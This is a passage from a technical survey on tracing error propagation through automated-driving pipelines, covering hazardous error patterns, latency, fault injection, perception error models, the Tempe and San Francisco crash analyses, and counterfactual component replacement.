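- **Tracker:** false object in one image → no error
- **Tracker:** wrong class → wrong class
- **Predictor:** wrong class → wrong path
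- **Planner:** wrong path → wrong target speed

These rules cover one error that arises in a component, one that a component masks, one that it passes on, and two that it transforms. The calculation starts with no errors on any connection. It applies every rule, adds the resulting errors to the connections, and repeats until no new errors appear. It always ends, even if the components form a loop, because the list of error kinds is finite and errors are never removed from a connection.

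Here too, the problem is the rule for the AI component. Engineers can read the tracker's rules from its code, but for a noisy image, the only rule they could defend for the detector is that its output may be correct or may contain any of the seven errors. If they apply that rule to the whole chain, they conclude that almost any error can appear almost anywhere, which is true but does not help an investigator choose where to look.

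### The same miss rate, scattered or in runs

Adding a probability to each rule would not be enough, because the order of the errors matters as well. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of images, and each miss is independent of the others. With *q* = 0.9 as the chance of a detection, the average number of images until the tracker has three consecutive detections is

(1 − *q*³) / ((1 − *q*) *q*³) = 0.271 / 0.0729 ≈ 3.7

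At 1.39 metres per image, the car travels an average of 5.2 metres before the tracker confirms the pedestrian. With a perfect detector, confirmation would take three images, or 4.2 metres, so the missed detections add an average of one metre.

If the detector still misses 10% of images, but in runs that average ten images, the chance of a detection in the image after a miss is only 1 in 10. A pedestrian who first appears during a run is first detected an average of ten images, or 1 second, later, and the car travels 13.9 metres in that time. The tracker needs at least two more images, which brings the distance to 16.7 metres. The car needs about 15 metres to stop from 50 km/h.

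Nine pedestrians in ten do not appear during a run of misses, and most of them are confirmed within three images. The danger is concentrated in the tenth who do. A detector whose misses are independent misses a pedestrian in all of her first ten images in one case in 10 billion, but for a detector whose misses come in runs, this happens to about one pedestrian in 26. A test that counts missed images would give both detectors the same score, because their accuracy is the same.

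Real misses are likely to occur in consecutive images because their causes persist. A dark coat stays dark from one image to the next, and the light hardly changes in a tenth of a second.

### Specifying a dangerous sequence

ISO 21448 describes how a functional insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour, but it gives engineers no means of writing down which series of errors is dangerous. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, supply one. STEAM is their temporal model of errors and failures. It defines a hazardous error sequence as a series of errors over time that makes the vehicle behave hazardously, such as misses in images 31 to 55. A hazardous error pattern describes a whole class of these sequences, for example by a minimum number of misses. MoSAFE is their method for deriving such patterns, and it works backwards from the vehicle to the sensor. They demonstrate it on a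 car that approaches a stationary vehicle at 15 metres per second:

1. They start with the correct behaviour. The car brakes gently, at 1 metre per second squared, and stops 5 metres short of the vehicle after 15 seconds, or 150 steps of 0.1 seconds.
2. They interrupt the braking in some of these steps and assume the worst, which is that the car accelerates meanwhile. They then calculate whether it can still stop by braking at up to 8 metres per second squared. With fewer than 19 interrupted steps, it always can.
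3. They go back to the planner. It fails to brake in exactly those steps in which the tracker reports no vehicle, so the limit for the tracker's misses is the same.
4. They go back to the tracker. It can bridge gaps in the detector's output but never creates new ones, so fewer than 19 missed images are also safe.

The calculation also covers severity. One long gap is more dangerous than several short ones of the same total length. A single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment led to an impact at 6 metres per second, while in another run two interruptions had to total 4 seconds to cause the same impact.

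The backward reasoning has to stop at the detector, because nobody can specify which images will make the network miss the vehicle. Czarnecki and Kuwajima instead use test recordings to estimate how often the dangerous pattern occurs for different kinds of vehicle, road and weather. The requirement on the detector is then an upper limit on how often it may produce the pattern. They also include patterns as events in a fault tree, which adds information about timing that a plain "obstacle not detected" event lacks.

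To check the method, they ran a real automated-driving program with a learned lidar detector in a detailed vehicle simulator. They deleted the stationary vehicle from consecutive object lists between the detector and the tracker, at the moment when their model predicted the greatest danger. The model had predicted that up to 16 consecutive misses would be safe, because the car could make up for 7 and the tracker would bridge the other 9. In the simulator, 23 misses caused no collisions in 100 runs, 24 caused a collision in 17% of runs, and 27 caused one in every run. The prediction erred on the safe side mainly because the real program accelerated less than the model assumed.

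Since this car stops within 56 images, Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose limiting the probability of 24 or more misses in 56. This limit distinguishes the two detectors with a 10% miss rate. For the detector whose misses are independent, the probability is about 2 in 10 billion. For the one whose misses come in runs averaging ten images, a run of at least 24 occurs in almost 4% of approaches. Not every such run would end in a collision, because the timing also matters.

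Counting misses regardless of order can also be too strict. Under the limit of 19 misses in 150 images, the detector with independent misses would fail in about 17% of approaches, although a tracker that bridges nine images would make nearly all of these failures harmless. For some scenarios, Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore also define patterns by the number of consecutive errors.

ISO 21448 calls for developers to identify the triggering conditions behind hazardous behaviour, but Czarnecki and Kuwajima consider this often infeasible for a neural network, and unnecessary for demonstrating safety if developers know the rate of dangerous patterns under each set of conditions. Knowing those rates may well be enough for a safety case, but a developer who has to repair the detector still needs to know what the missed vehicles have in common.

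The method also needs signals with a known meaning. Czarnecki and Kuwajima say this backward reasoning does not apply to chains made up mainly of neural networks that exchange learned vectors.

### Late data

An object list can be correct for the moment when the camera took the image and wrong by the time the brakes respond. In many vehicles each component runs as a periodic task, which starts at fixed intervals, reads the newest data it finds and writes a result. If an object list arrives just after the tracker has started, it waits almost a full period for the next start. After that the tracker needs its response time, which runs from the start of the task to the finished result and includes interruptions by other tasks. For a chain of tasks with periods *T*ᵢ and worst-case response times *R*ᵢ, the latency *L* therefore cannot exceed the sum of both over all tasks:

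*L* ≤ Σᵢ (*T*ᵢ + *R*ᵢ)

Suppose the tasks in the braking chain have these values:

| Task | Period (ms) | Worst-case response time (ms) | Sum (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 100 | 60 | 160 |
| Tracker | 100 | 5 | 105 |
| Trajectory predictor | 100 | 30 | 130 |
| Planner | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Brake controller | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Whole chain | 360 | 107 | 467 |

The response times add up to only 107 milliseconds, but the brake pressure may lag 467 milliseconds behind the image, and in that time the car travels 6.5 metres. Most of the delay is time that data spends waiting for the next task to start. Starting each task as soon as its input arrives could save several times as much as a faster network, which would save 60 milliseconds at most. The 467-millisecond bound is usually pessimistic, because it assumes that every task just misses its input in the same pass through the chain.

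It is valid only if each response time is a true maximum and each task finishes before its next start. Developers can find this hard to guarantee for an AI component. A network with a fixed structure does roughly the same arithmetic for every image, but the step that resolves overlapping detections takes longer in a crowded street, and several networks may compete for one processor. If the detector takes 160 milliseconds to process an image, it is still busy when the next one arrives. If it skips that next image, the delay causes a miss that affects every person in view.

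Delays and misses also add up. A planner that has no information about the age of its data places the pedestrian several metres too far away, and this error comes on top of the time the tracker took to confirm her. Czarnecki and Kuwajima left delays out of their basic example. When they compared their model with the real program, they included delays by adding the car's reaction time to each interruption of braking.

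### Separating primary from propagated errors

An error log does not show which errors a component made on its own. If the detector misses a car and the next component then reports a wrong location, the miss may have caused the wrong location, or the second component may have failed independently. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many errors are primary and how many are propagated from the times at which they occur. It assumes that an upstream error makes a downstream error more likely but not certain.

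In their model, a module's errors arrive at a rate λ(*t*) that rises after each upstream error and then falls back. In the form that they used to generate test data, with one upstream module, it is

λ(*t*) = λ₀ + Σⱼ αβ e^(−β(*t* − *t*ⱼ))

Here λ₀ is the rate of primary errors, and the sum runs over all earlier upstream errors, which happened at times *t*ⱼ. The parameter α is the average number of downstream errors that one upstream error triggers, and β sets how quickly the upstream error's influence fades. If there are several upstream modules, each has its own α and β.

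Pan and colleagues find the values with a repeated two-part calculation known as expectation-maximisation:

1. They begin with guesses for λ₀, α and β.
2. For each downstream error, they calculate the probability that it is primary, which is λ₀/λ(*t*), and the probability that each earlier upstream error triggered it.
3. They use these probabilities as fractional counts to calculate better values for λ₀, α and β.
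4. They repeat the last two steps until the values settle.

Every downstream error has to be paired with every earlier upstream one, so the work grows with the square of the number of errors. Pan and colleagues reduce this work by splitting the recording into windows and pairing only errors within the same window.

They first tried this on artificial data with known parameter values. Two upstream modules each produced 0.2 errors per unit of time, and the downstream module had λ₀ = 0.5 and α = β = 0.3. When 5,000 units of time were divided into 100 windows, the estimates averaged 0.494 for λ₀ and about 0.28 for α over 100 repetitions. With 500 windows, the averages were 0.533 and 0.25. Many upstream errors then fell in an earlier window than the downstream errors they caused, and the calculation counted those downstream errors as primary.

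The model can estimate the totals well and still be unreliable for classifying single errors. With these values, the two upstream modules trigger 0.12 downstream errors per unit of time, so about 19% of all downstream errors are propagated. But a single upstream error raises the downstream rate by at most αβ = 0.09, compared with a primary rate of 0.5. If a downstream error follows immediately, the probability that the upstream error triggered it is only about 15%. An investigator who always picked the more likely label would therefore call practically every error primary and be wrong about nearly one in five. The labels would be more accurate in a chain where errors propagate more strongly.

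Pan and colleagues then used a driving simulator in which a camera detector and a lidar detector passed their results to a module that located objects. They injected errors into both detectors at rates meant to represent bad weather, such as 60% for each in fog, and 40% for the camera and 25% for the lidar in snow. The conditions lasted for the full 200 seconds in four scenarios and were intermittent in three. They fitted the model to the first 180 seconds and used it to predict the number of errors in the last 20. They repeated each scenario 30 times and compared their predictions with those of three standard reliability models.

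In steady conditions, all the models performed about equally well. When the weather varied, the new model's predictions were clearly more accurate. Part of that advantage is expected, because the standard models' formulas depend only on time and not on upstream errors. Pan and colleagues tested how well the model predicts the number of errors, but not whether it labels any particular error correctly.

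Two of their assumptions also fit learned components poorly. First, they treat the rate of primary errors as constant because safety standards demand consistent performance. But if a detector often misses people in dark coats at dusk, its primary error rate changes with the street and the time of day. Second, they infer propagation from timing. If fog makes the camera detector miss a car and independently disturbs the locating module a moment later, the first error appears to have caused the second. To check whether it did, an engineer would have to correct the detector's output and run the scene again.

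### Errors that return through the road

Most of these methods follow errors from the sensor towards the brakes, but in a closed loop, errors also travel back from the brakes to the camera.

The planner can sometimes compensate for an error. In a further calculation, Czarnecki and Kuwajima made the car brake 14% too weakly throughout its approach to the stationary vehicle. Because the planner recalculates the necessary braking at every step, it commanded harder braking as the distance shrank, and the car overshot its intended stopping point by less than 2.5 centimetres. Even with half the intended braking, the overshoot stayed below 2 metres, within the 5 metres in reserve. Interruptions were much harder to make up for. After a gap of 1.9 seconds, the car had to brake at 2 metres per second squared instead of 1, and after another gap of 2.1 seconds it could no longer stop in time even at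 8.

The loop can also create errors. When a car brakes, its nose dips and the camera tilts down. Suppose the detector calculates distance from the point where the pedestrian's feet meet the road, using a camera 1.4 metres above the ground, and does not correct for the tilt. With the car level, a pedestrian 30 metres away appears 2.7 degrees below the horizontal. If the nose dips by half a degree, she appears 2.2 degrees below it, and the detector estimates her distance as 37 metres. The planner relaxes the brakes, the nose rises, the estimate returns to 30 metres, and the planner brakes hard again.

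Hiller and colleagues follow a feedback loop only once when they trace an error, because each further pass is less probable. That is reasonable for finding the most likely path, but the braking loop runs ten times a second, so the effects of repeated passes add up. If one wrong image leads to another with probability *r*, an average of *r*/(1 − *r*) more wrong images follow it. That is one more for *r* = 0.5 and nine more for *r* = 0.9, which makes a run as long as the one that hid the pedestrian for a second.

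Pan and colleagues' model also lacks the path from the brakes back to the camera, because it lets errors enter a module only from the stage directly before it. In the example of the dipping nose, the model would count the wrong distances as the detector's primary errors, although they appear only when the car brakes.

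## Propagation observed in injection experiments and in two crashes

Engineers use fault trees and probabilities to predict how errors spread through a chain, and fault injection to test these predictions. In fault injection, they deliberately introduce a fault or an error and observe its effect. They run a scenario undisturbed, run it again with the injected error, and compare the two recordings component by component. The share of injected errors that reach a component's output estimates its error permeability.

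In the braking chain, an engineer could flip a bit in the processor that runs the detector to test how well the network tolerates faulty hardware, or darken the image before it reaches the detector to test how the network handles bad input. Deleting the pedestrian from the object list before the tracker reads it would show only how the components after the detector handle a missed detection.

### Flipped bits in the processor

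Radiation can cause a soft error, which flips a bit in a chip without damaging the chip. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2017) studied how soft errors affect networks that run on accelerators, which are processors built for neural-network arithmetic. It found that the effect depends on the number format, the values themselves, how the hardware reuses data, and the types of layer in the network.

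The number format affects how much a single bit flip can change a stored value. Suppose a network stores 0.5 as a 16-bit floating-point number. Flipping the last bit changes it to about 0.5005, which will hardly ever change the result, but flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes it to 32,768. In a 16-bit fixed-point format with ten bits after the binary point, a single flip can change the value by at most 32.

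Reuse and layer type also affect how a bit flip propagates. An accelerator may load a weight once and use it in thousands of multiplications, so a flip in the stored weight corrupts all of them, while a flip in one product corrupts only that product. Layers that pass on only the largest of several neighbouring values mask a flip that makes a value too small, but not one that makes it far too large.

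The usual protection is to do every calculation twice and compare the results. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2025) looks back on the earlier work and says this adds too much overhead for neural networks. Knowing which flips are dangerous allows protection with less overhead. If the values in a layer normally stay below 100, for example, a range check will catch the 32,768.

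These experiments cover random hardware faults and can't reveal a functional insufficiency, such as the detector's weakness with dark coats. A wrong output from the network also doesn't necessarily make the car fail, so an engineer assessing the danger has to run the rest of the chain.

### Bad images in a taxiing aircraft

In *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, He, Yu and colleagues did run the rest of the chain, which was short. They examined a system that steers a simulated aircraft along the centre line of a runway in the flight simulator X-Plane. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and how far its heading is off. A simple controller turns these estimates into a command for the rudder, which is linked to the front wheel on the ground.

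He and colleagues injected wrong brightness, low contrast and dirt on the lens. Trying every combination would have taken too many runs, so they used SYSAI, an analysis tool developed at NASA, to choose them:

1. SYSAI picks a setting, such as a certain brightness and contrast, and runs the simulator with it. In the brightness and contrast experiment, a run lasted for 1,500 images.
2. It records the aircraft's greatest distance from the centre line.
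3. It adds the result to a statistical model that estimates this distance for settings not yet tried.
4. It picks the next setting where another run would improve the model most, preferably near the boundary between safe and unsafe runs.

The system was very sensitive to brightness and contrast, and the boundary of the safe region was not a straight line. An engineer therefore could not have worked out which combinations were safe by testing each setting separately. In most of the unsuccessful runs, the aircraft veered left onto the grass.

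So many runs failed on the same side, which suggests that the network's errors were a steady bias rather than scatter around the right answer. Feedback cannot remove this bias. If the network places the aircraft 2 metres too far to the right but gets its heading correct, the controller steers left until the estimated distance from the centre line is zero, and the aircraft then rolls along 2 metres to the left of the line. By contrast, in Czarnecki and Kuwajima's calculation with weak brakes, the planner could compensate because it still had the true distance to the obstacle.

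To imitate dirt or an insect, He and colleagues placed a black square of 10 pixels at different positions in the image. In most positions it had little effect, but near the horizon and near the aircraft's front wheel it made the steering drastically worse. A test with dirt in only one position, or an average over all positions, could easily have missed this.

Another experiment varied only the time of day. Runs mostly succeeded between about 9 am, when the training images were taken, and 1 pm. After that, the success rate fell sharply because part of the wing cast a shadow on the runway. The camera was working properly and the shadow was real, so this was a functional insufficiency with a triggering condition. An engineer listing camera faults to inject would probably not have included the shadow.

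The experiments measured the aircraft's position but not the error in the network's estimate for each image. One run counted as unsuccessful because the engine ran out of fuel and the aircraft never moved. From the outcome alone, it looks like another failure caused by the camera. Since the simulator provides the aircraft's true position, engineers could record the network's error in the same runs and separate such cases.

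### Wrong messages between components

When engineers change a message, they know exactly which error the next component received. Czarnecki and Kuwajima did this by deleting the stationary vehicle from the object lists, and they found a sharp boundary between harmless and dangerous gaps in the lists.

The 100 collision-free runs with 23 misses do not rule out a true collision rate of 3%, because at that rate about one in 20 series of 100 runs would still have no collisions. The collision rate for 24 misses applies only to a 24-image gap at the most dangerous moment. The same gap much earlier in the approach might do no harm.

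Pan and colleagues injected errors into their two detectors and counted the errors that followed in the next module, but they did not count collisions. Their results can therefore support a model of how errors propagate between components, but not an estimate of how many perception errors end in a failure.

The number of possible injections is a practical problem. If a chain has 50 signals and an engineer can corrupt each one in any of 200 images and in five ways, one 20-second scenario allows 50,000 single injections. Most will probably have no effect because a later component masks them.

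*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) introduced a method for choosing which faults to inject. Its tool, DriveFI, can change hardware and software states in a driving system, either at random or by what the paper calls Bayesian fault injection. In Bayesian fault injection, DriveFI uses a probabilistic model of the driving system to calculate what the car would do if a certain value were wrong at a certain moment. It can then concentrate on the faults and situations most likely to violate a safety condition. The paper reports a 3,690-fold speedup, enough to shorten a year-long search to less than two and a half hours.

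Because the model selects injections that are likely to be dangerous, the share that prove dangerous does not measure how often the car will crash in use. Suppose 50 of the 50,000 injections are dangerous, and the model selects 100, of which 40 are dangerous. The engineer has quickly found most of the dangerous injections, but the share in the selection is 40%, compared with 0.1% among all the injections. Even the 0.1% is calculated as if every injection were equally likely in traffic. The model may also wrongly predict that a dangerous fault is harmless, in which case the fault may never be simulated.

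### Making injected errors realistic

A more basic objection is that a trained network may never make the errors that engineers inject. Engineers tend to inject errors that are easy to program, such as deleting an object from every tenth list or adding random noise to an object's position. Real errors last for many images, depend on distance and light, and occur in combination. For a barely detectable pedestrian, the network may output a wrong position, an unstable class and a low confidence at once.

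The difference can distort the results in both directions. Suppose the detector's position error has a typical size of 0.3 metres. A common way to describe how it persists from one image to the next is

*e*ₜ = *ρe*ₜ₋₁ + noise

where *e*ₜ is the error in image *t*, and *ρ* lies between 0, for errors that are independent in every image, and 1, for an error that never changes. The tracker calculates speed from two images 0.1 seconds apart. With *ρ* = 0, the typical speed error is 0.3 × √2 / 0.1, or 4.2 metres per second. With *ρ* = 0.95 and the same typical position error, it is just under 1 metre per second.

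If the tracker averages the position over ten images, independent errors largely cancel out and leave an error of about 0.1 metres, while persistent errors leave almost 0.3 metres. If the real errors persist, an engineer who injects independent noise will therefore greatly overestimate the error in the speed and greatly underestimate the error in the averaged position.

A perception error model is meant to solve this problem. It is a statistical description of the errors that a real detector makes. To build it, engineers compare the detector's recorded outputs with the true positions of the objects and measure how often each kind of error occurs and how long it lasts. The simulator then produces errors with the same statistics and passes the imperfect object lists to the tracker, so it needs neither images nor the detector.

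The simplest useful model of missed pedestrians has two probabilities. Suppose 10,000 labelled images contain 1,000 misses in 100 separate runs. After a miss, the run ends with probability 100/1,000, or 0.1. After a detection, a new run begins with probability 100/9,000, or about 0.011. A simulator that draws misses with these probabilities reproduces both the 10% miss rate and the average run of ten images. Injecting misses independently would not reproduce that run length. Engineers can estimate the two probabilities separately for near and distant pedestrians, for day and night, or for partly hidden people.

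This answers the objection only for errors that are in the recordings. A run of misses that occurs once in a million images is unlikely to appear in 10,000. If the engineers did not record what pedestrians wore, the model will give everyone an average miss rate, even if the detector often misses people in dark coats and rarely misses people in light ones. Retraining the detector also makes the model outdated. Because the model produces errors without images, it can show that a run of 24 misses is dangerous but not why the detector missed the pedestrian.

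Injection into the image and injection into the message therefore complement each other. An engineer can use images to find out which errors the detector makes, then fit a model to those errors and use it to run the rest of the chain thousands of times. The dangerous cases then need to be rerun with real or simulated images to check that the detector can produce those errors.

Crashes provide evidence from real errors, which investigators can trace through the chain if the car recorded its internal messages. Public reports on two crashes of automated test or taxi vehicles contain enough detail to do this.

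### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had access to the driving system's recordings. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

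The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to continue along that lane. When the class changed, the system discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. An object of the class "other" had no goal, so the system predicted that it would stay where it was.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
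|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary | none |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | none |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane to the left | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between stationary and along the left lane | none |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | none |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane | none |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane | plan to steer around her |
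| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | alarm, start of a gentle slowdown |

The car travelled at about 71 km/h for most of this time. It had begun to slow slightly, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

When the system recognised the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had introduced this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the system was meant to check the hazard and the operator behind the wheel was meant to take over. She got no alert at that point, and she had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. After the second had passed, the system still did not brake hard, because its designers had allowed hard braking only when it could prevent a collision. The car hit the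 pedestrian at 63 km/h.

#### Which error came first

The wrong classification was the first error in the chain, and no earlier component caused it. It is harder to tell which component caused the wrong predicted paths. In *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024) use this crash to show that a record of internal messages may not be enough to identify the cause. The record shows that the prediction was wrong, but not whether the predictor would still have been wrong with the right class as input.

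The NTSB's description of the design suggests that both the classifier and the predictor were at fault. The system did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It might have predicted such a crossing from her movement, but only if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian. The predictor's error was thus partly propagated from the classifier and partly primary, because its specification left out people who cross outside crosswalks. Discarding her earlier positions made the wrong classification much more harmful, because they would have shown her moving steadily towards the car's lane.

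By a rough estimate from the recorded speeds, only predictions made about 2.5 seconds or more before the impact could have let the car stop in time within the system's braking limits. The system could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and needed 1.4 seconds to build up to that. At 2.5 seconds before the impact, the car was about 48 metres away and would have needed about 42 metres to stop. At 1.5 seconds, it was 28 metres away and would have needed about 40.

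By the time the system recognised the emergency, it was too late to avoid the crash, and the delay could affect only its severity. If the car had started braking immediately under the same limits, it would have hit the pedestrian at roughly 50 to 56 km/h. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and let the braking force build up four times as fast. With both changes, the estimated impact speed falls to between 35 and 38 km/h.

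#### Two simulations after the crash

Uber reran the scenario in simulation with its September 2018 software. The new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. By then Uber had changed how the system predicted paths, kept earlier positions and handled emergencies, and the classification was also correct this time. The simulation therefore shows that the new software as a whole would have prevented the crash, but not which change was decisive. To find out, engineers would have to change one component's output at a time and rerun the scenario.

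Volvo simulated its own emergency braking, which was built into the car but switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. In 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, the car avoided her, and in the other three it hit her at less than 16 km/h. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so the simulation tested when the system would have braked but not whether it would have recognised her in the dark. In a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research, a real car either avoided a moving dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

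Tests of single components could have missed the problem, which came from combining a detector whose labels changed with a predictor that discarded an object's earlier positions at each change. Lidar tracked the woman for more than five seconds, so the detector would have scored well in a test that checked only whether it found an object. A predictor test with clean, stable labels would never have triggered this discarding. To find the problem, an engineer would have had to feed real detector outputs to the predictor or inject changing labels.

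### San Francisco, October 2023

The AI components played different roles in the two parts of the second crash, the collision and the dragging that followed. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and then drove on for about 6 metres with her underneath.

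The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the causes, and Cruise (2024) published the analysis together with a report by its lawyers. Koopman (2024) describes them as stand-alone parts of one file. The lawyers' report has 109 pages, mainly on who knew what and when, and Exponent's has 86 redacted pages on the technical causes. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and many passages on perception and collision detection are blacked out.

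#### Before the taxi hit her

The taxi had correctly recognised and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision between them. But the system checked only whether either path would conflict with the taxi's own, not whether the two might collide with each other, so it did not slow down. A test of the predictor would have found no error in either path.

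The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. Within a second, the taxi's classification and tracking of her became intermittent. She landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The taxi sent its first braking command 0.25 seconds before impact and was still travelling at 30 km/h when it hit her.

Exponent concluded that the taxi might have been unable to avoid her even if it had reacted to the first collision. This is hard to reconcile with its finding that a braking command 0.78 seconds before the impact would still have prevented contact. The first collision happened 2.1 seconds before that moment. The redacted passages may explain this, but on the published figures, a system that braked as soon as the Nissan hit her would have had time to stop.

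#### How a wrong position led to the pull-over

What happened after the impact is a clearer case of propagation:

1. Immediately before the impact, the taxi's lidar sensors could see little of the pedestrian except a raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The tracking information did not match her actual position.
2. The collision detection system correctly registered an impact. To work out where on the car it had happened, it used the tracking information and concluded that she was at the side and not in front.
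3. For a side impact, the system chose a less severe response. Instead of making an emergency stop, the taxi was to pull over and stop in the outermost lane.
4. The taxi was already in the outermost lane. The edge of that lane was wrongly labelled in its map, so the system did not accept the place and moved off again.
5. The taxi reached 12 km/h while dragging the pedestrian. Her legs were visible to one of its cameras throughout, and the system briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.
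6. The left rear wheel did not turn like the others. After 5.8 seconds, the difference made the system conclude that the vehicle was impaired, and it ordered an immediate stop.

The check that ended the dragging compared the wheels, and at no point did the system recognise that a person was under the car.

Exponent named the false conclusion about a side impact as the root cause of the second movement. That conclusion was largely a propagated error, because it followed from a wrong position, which was the primary error. The mislabelled lane edge was a separate primary error in the map data, unrelated to perception. Both primary errors seem to have been necessary for the second movement. With the right position, the taxi would have made an emergency stop, and with the right map, it would already have been where the pull-over was meant to take it. Exponent did not report a simulation that corrected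 only one of them.

The collision detector may also have been partly at fault, because it relied on tracking at a moment when a person is likely to be too close to the car, or too low, for the sensors to detect properly. We cannot tell from the redacted analysis whether other signals could have corrected the position. Exponent found that the taxi had stopped classifying her as a pedestrian, but that this did not affect its response, because the collision system treated every object that was not a vehicle as a vulnerable person.

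Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash, much as the driving system in Tempe had reported no sensor failure. Cruise nevertheless recalled the software, and the recall affected 950 vehicles according to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Cruise said the problem could occur after a collision with a pedestrian who was low on the ground in the vehicle's path. Such a collision is a triggering condition in the sense of ISO 21448.

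Testing the components separately would probably have missed this failure too. Given correct positions, the collision detector would presumably have reported a frontal impact. A tracking test would have counted a few bad positions in the last fraction of a second, when it was already too late to avoid her. The pull-over worked as designed. Even a simulation of the whole chain would have missed the dragging if it ended at the first collision, as Terrosi and colleagues' runs without a monitor did.

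## Locating the faulty component by replacing outputs and running again

A simulated test gives one verdict for the whole run, but Wan and colleagues count 600 to 1,200 executions of each component in a test of one to two minutes. If the detector misses the pedestrian in 20 of 1,200 images and the run fails, the verdict "failed" does not apply to the detector's other 1,180 outputs.

Because of this gap, engineers cannot directly apply spectrum-based fault localisation, a standard technique for ordinary software. Developers run many tests, record which lines of code each test executes, and look for lines that appear mainly in failing tests. The widely used Tarantula score rates a line *l* as

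suspiciousness(*l*) = (*f*(*l*)/*F*) / (*f*(*l*)/*F* + *p*(*l*)/*P*)

*F* and *P* are the numbers of failing and passing tests, and *f*(*l*) and *p*(*l*) are the numbers of each that execute line *l*. A line that only failing tests execute scores 1, and a line that every test executes scores 0.5. Shaw and colleagues explain that most modules in a driving system run in every scenario, so most of the code would score about 0.5.

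Engineers could instead treat each execution of a component as a separate test, but they would then need a verdict on each one. They may also have only one run. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) presents a method that first identifies a module and then searches its code. The paper leaves spectrum-based localisation out of its comparison because the method starts from a single failing run. Even a correct verdict on every execution would help little with a neural network, since the network runs much the same code whether it detects a pedestrian or misses one.

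### People as substitutes for learned components

Counterfactual replacement works without those verdicts. An engineer replaces one component's output with the correct output, runs the scenario again and checks whether the failure disappears. If the car stops when the tracker receives correct object lists, the collision depended on errors in the original lists.

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017), an early study of learned pipelines, had people correct the outputs of components in a system that writes captions for images. In that system, a visual detector lists words for what is in the image. A language model, which does not receive the image as input, turns the words into 500 candidate sentences, and a reranker picks the sentence that fits the image best. For 1,000 images, paid online workers corrected a component's output, the system used the corrected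 output to complete the caption, and workers judged the result.

| Corrected output | Satisfactory captions | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Detector | 68.0% | 18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 50% |

The system's designers had assumed that improving the detector would help more than improving the reranker. The results contradicted this assumption, although the three corrections were not equally strong. The reranker comes last, so the workers' chosen caption went straight to the output. For the language model, workers could only remove bad sentences, not write better ones, so the 3% does not mean that the language model was nearly perfect. In some cases, correcting the detector had no effect because the language model could not form a sensible sentence from the corrected words.

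Nushi and colleagues call such components entangled. In one example, a caption mentioned a blender that was not in the picture. The detector had listed "blender" with a low score of 0.57, the language model had built an odd sentence around it, and the reranker had chosen that sentence despite the low score. To detect entanglement, engineers have to correct the components both singly and together, because correcting either of two entangled components may change little, while correcting both helps a great deal. This barely shows in the averages. The three separate corrections gained 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 percentage points, 27.5 in total, and correcting everything gained 29.1.

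Correcting an early component can make the final output worse, which Nushi and colleagues call non-monotonic error. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After workers removed the word, the language model, which gave a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses, produced a worse caption about a person instead. Across all 1,000 images, correcting only the words for activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. This difference of seven captions could be chance, but one would expect correct words to increase the share.

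The same could happen in the braking chain. Suppose the detector always reports distances 20% too short, and engineers have tuned the planner to brake when the reported distance falls to 14 metres. The true distance is then 17.5 metres, and the car stops in time. With a correct detector, the planner brakes at a true distance of 14 metres, which is too late because the car needs 15 metres to stop.

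### From a collision to one message

Nushi and colleagues paid people up to $1,850 to correct 1,000 images, and a driving test contains thousands of messages that depend on one another. Wan and colleagues instead take the correct outputs, which they call idealised substitutes, from the simulator. The simulator stores every road user's position and scripted path, so it can supply the true object lists, future paths and position of the car. To replace the controller, it moves the car exactly along the planned path.

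The planner has no such substitute. No known algorithm is sure to find the best path in the time available, and, as Wan and colleagues remark, developers who had one would not need to debug their planner. Their procedure, which also covers broken traffic rules and journeys that the car fails to complete, therefore treats the planner separately:

1. They replace the outputs of all other components. If the failure still occurs, they attribute it to the planner.
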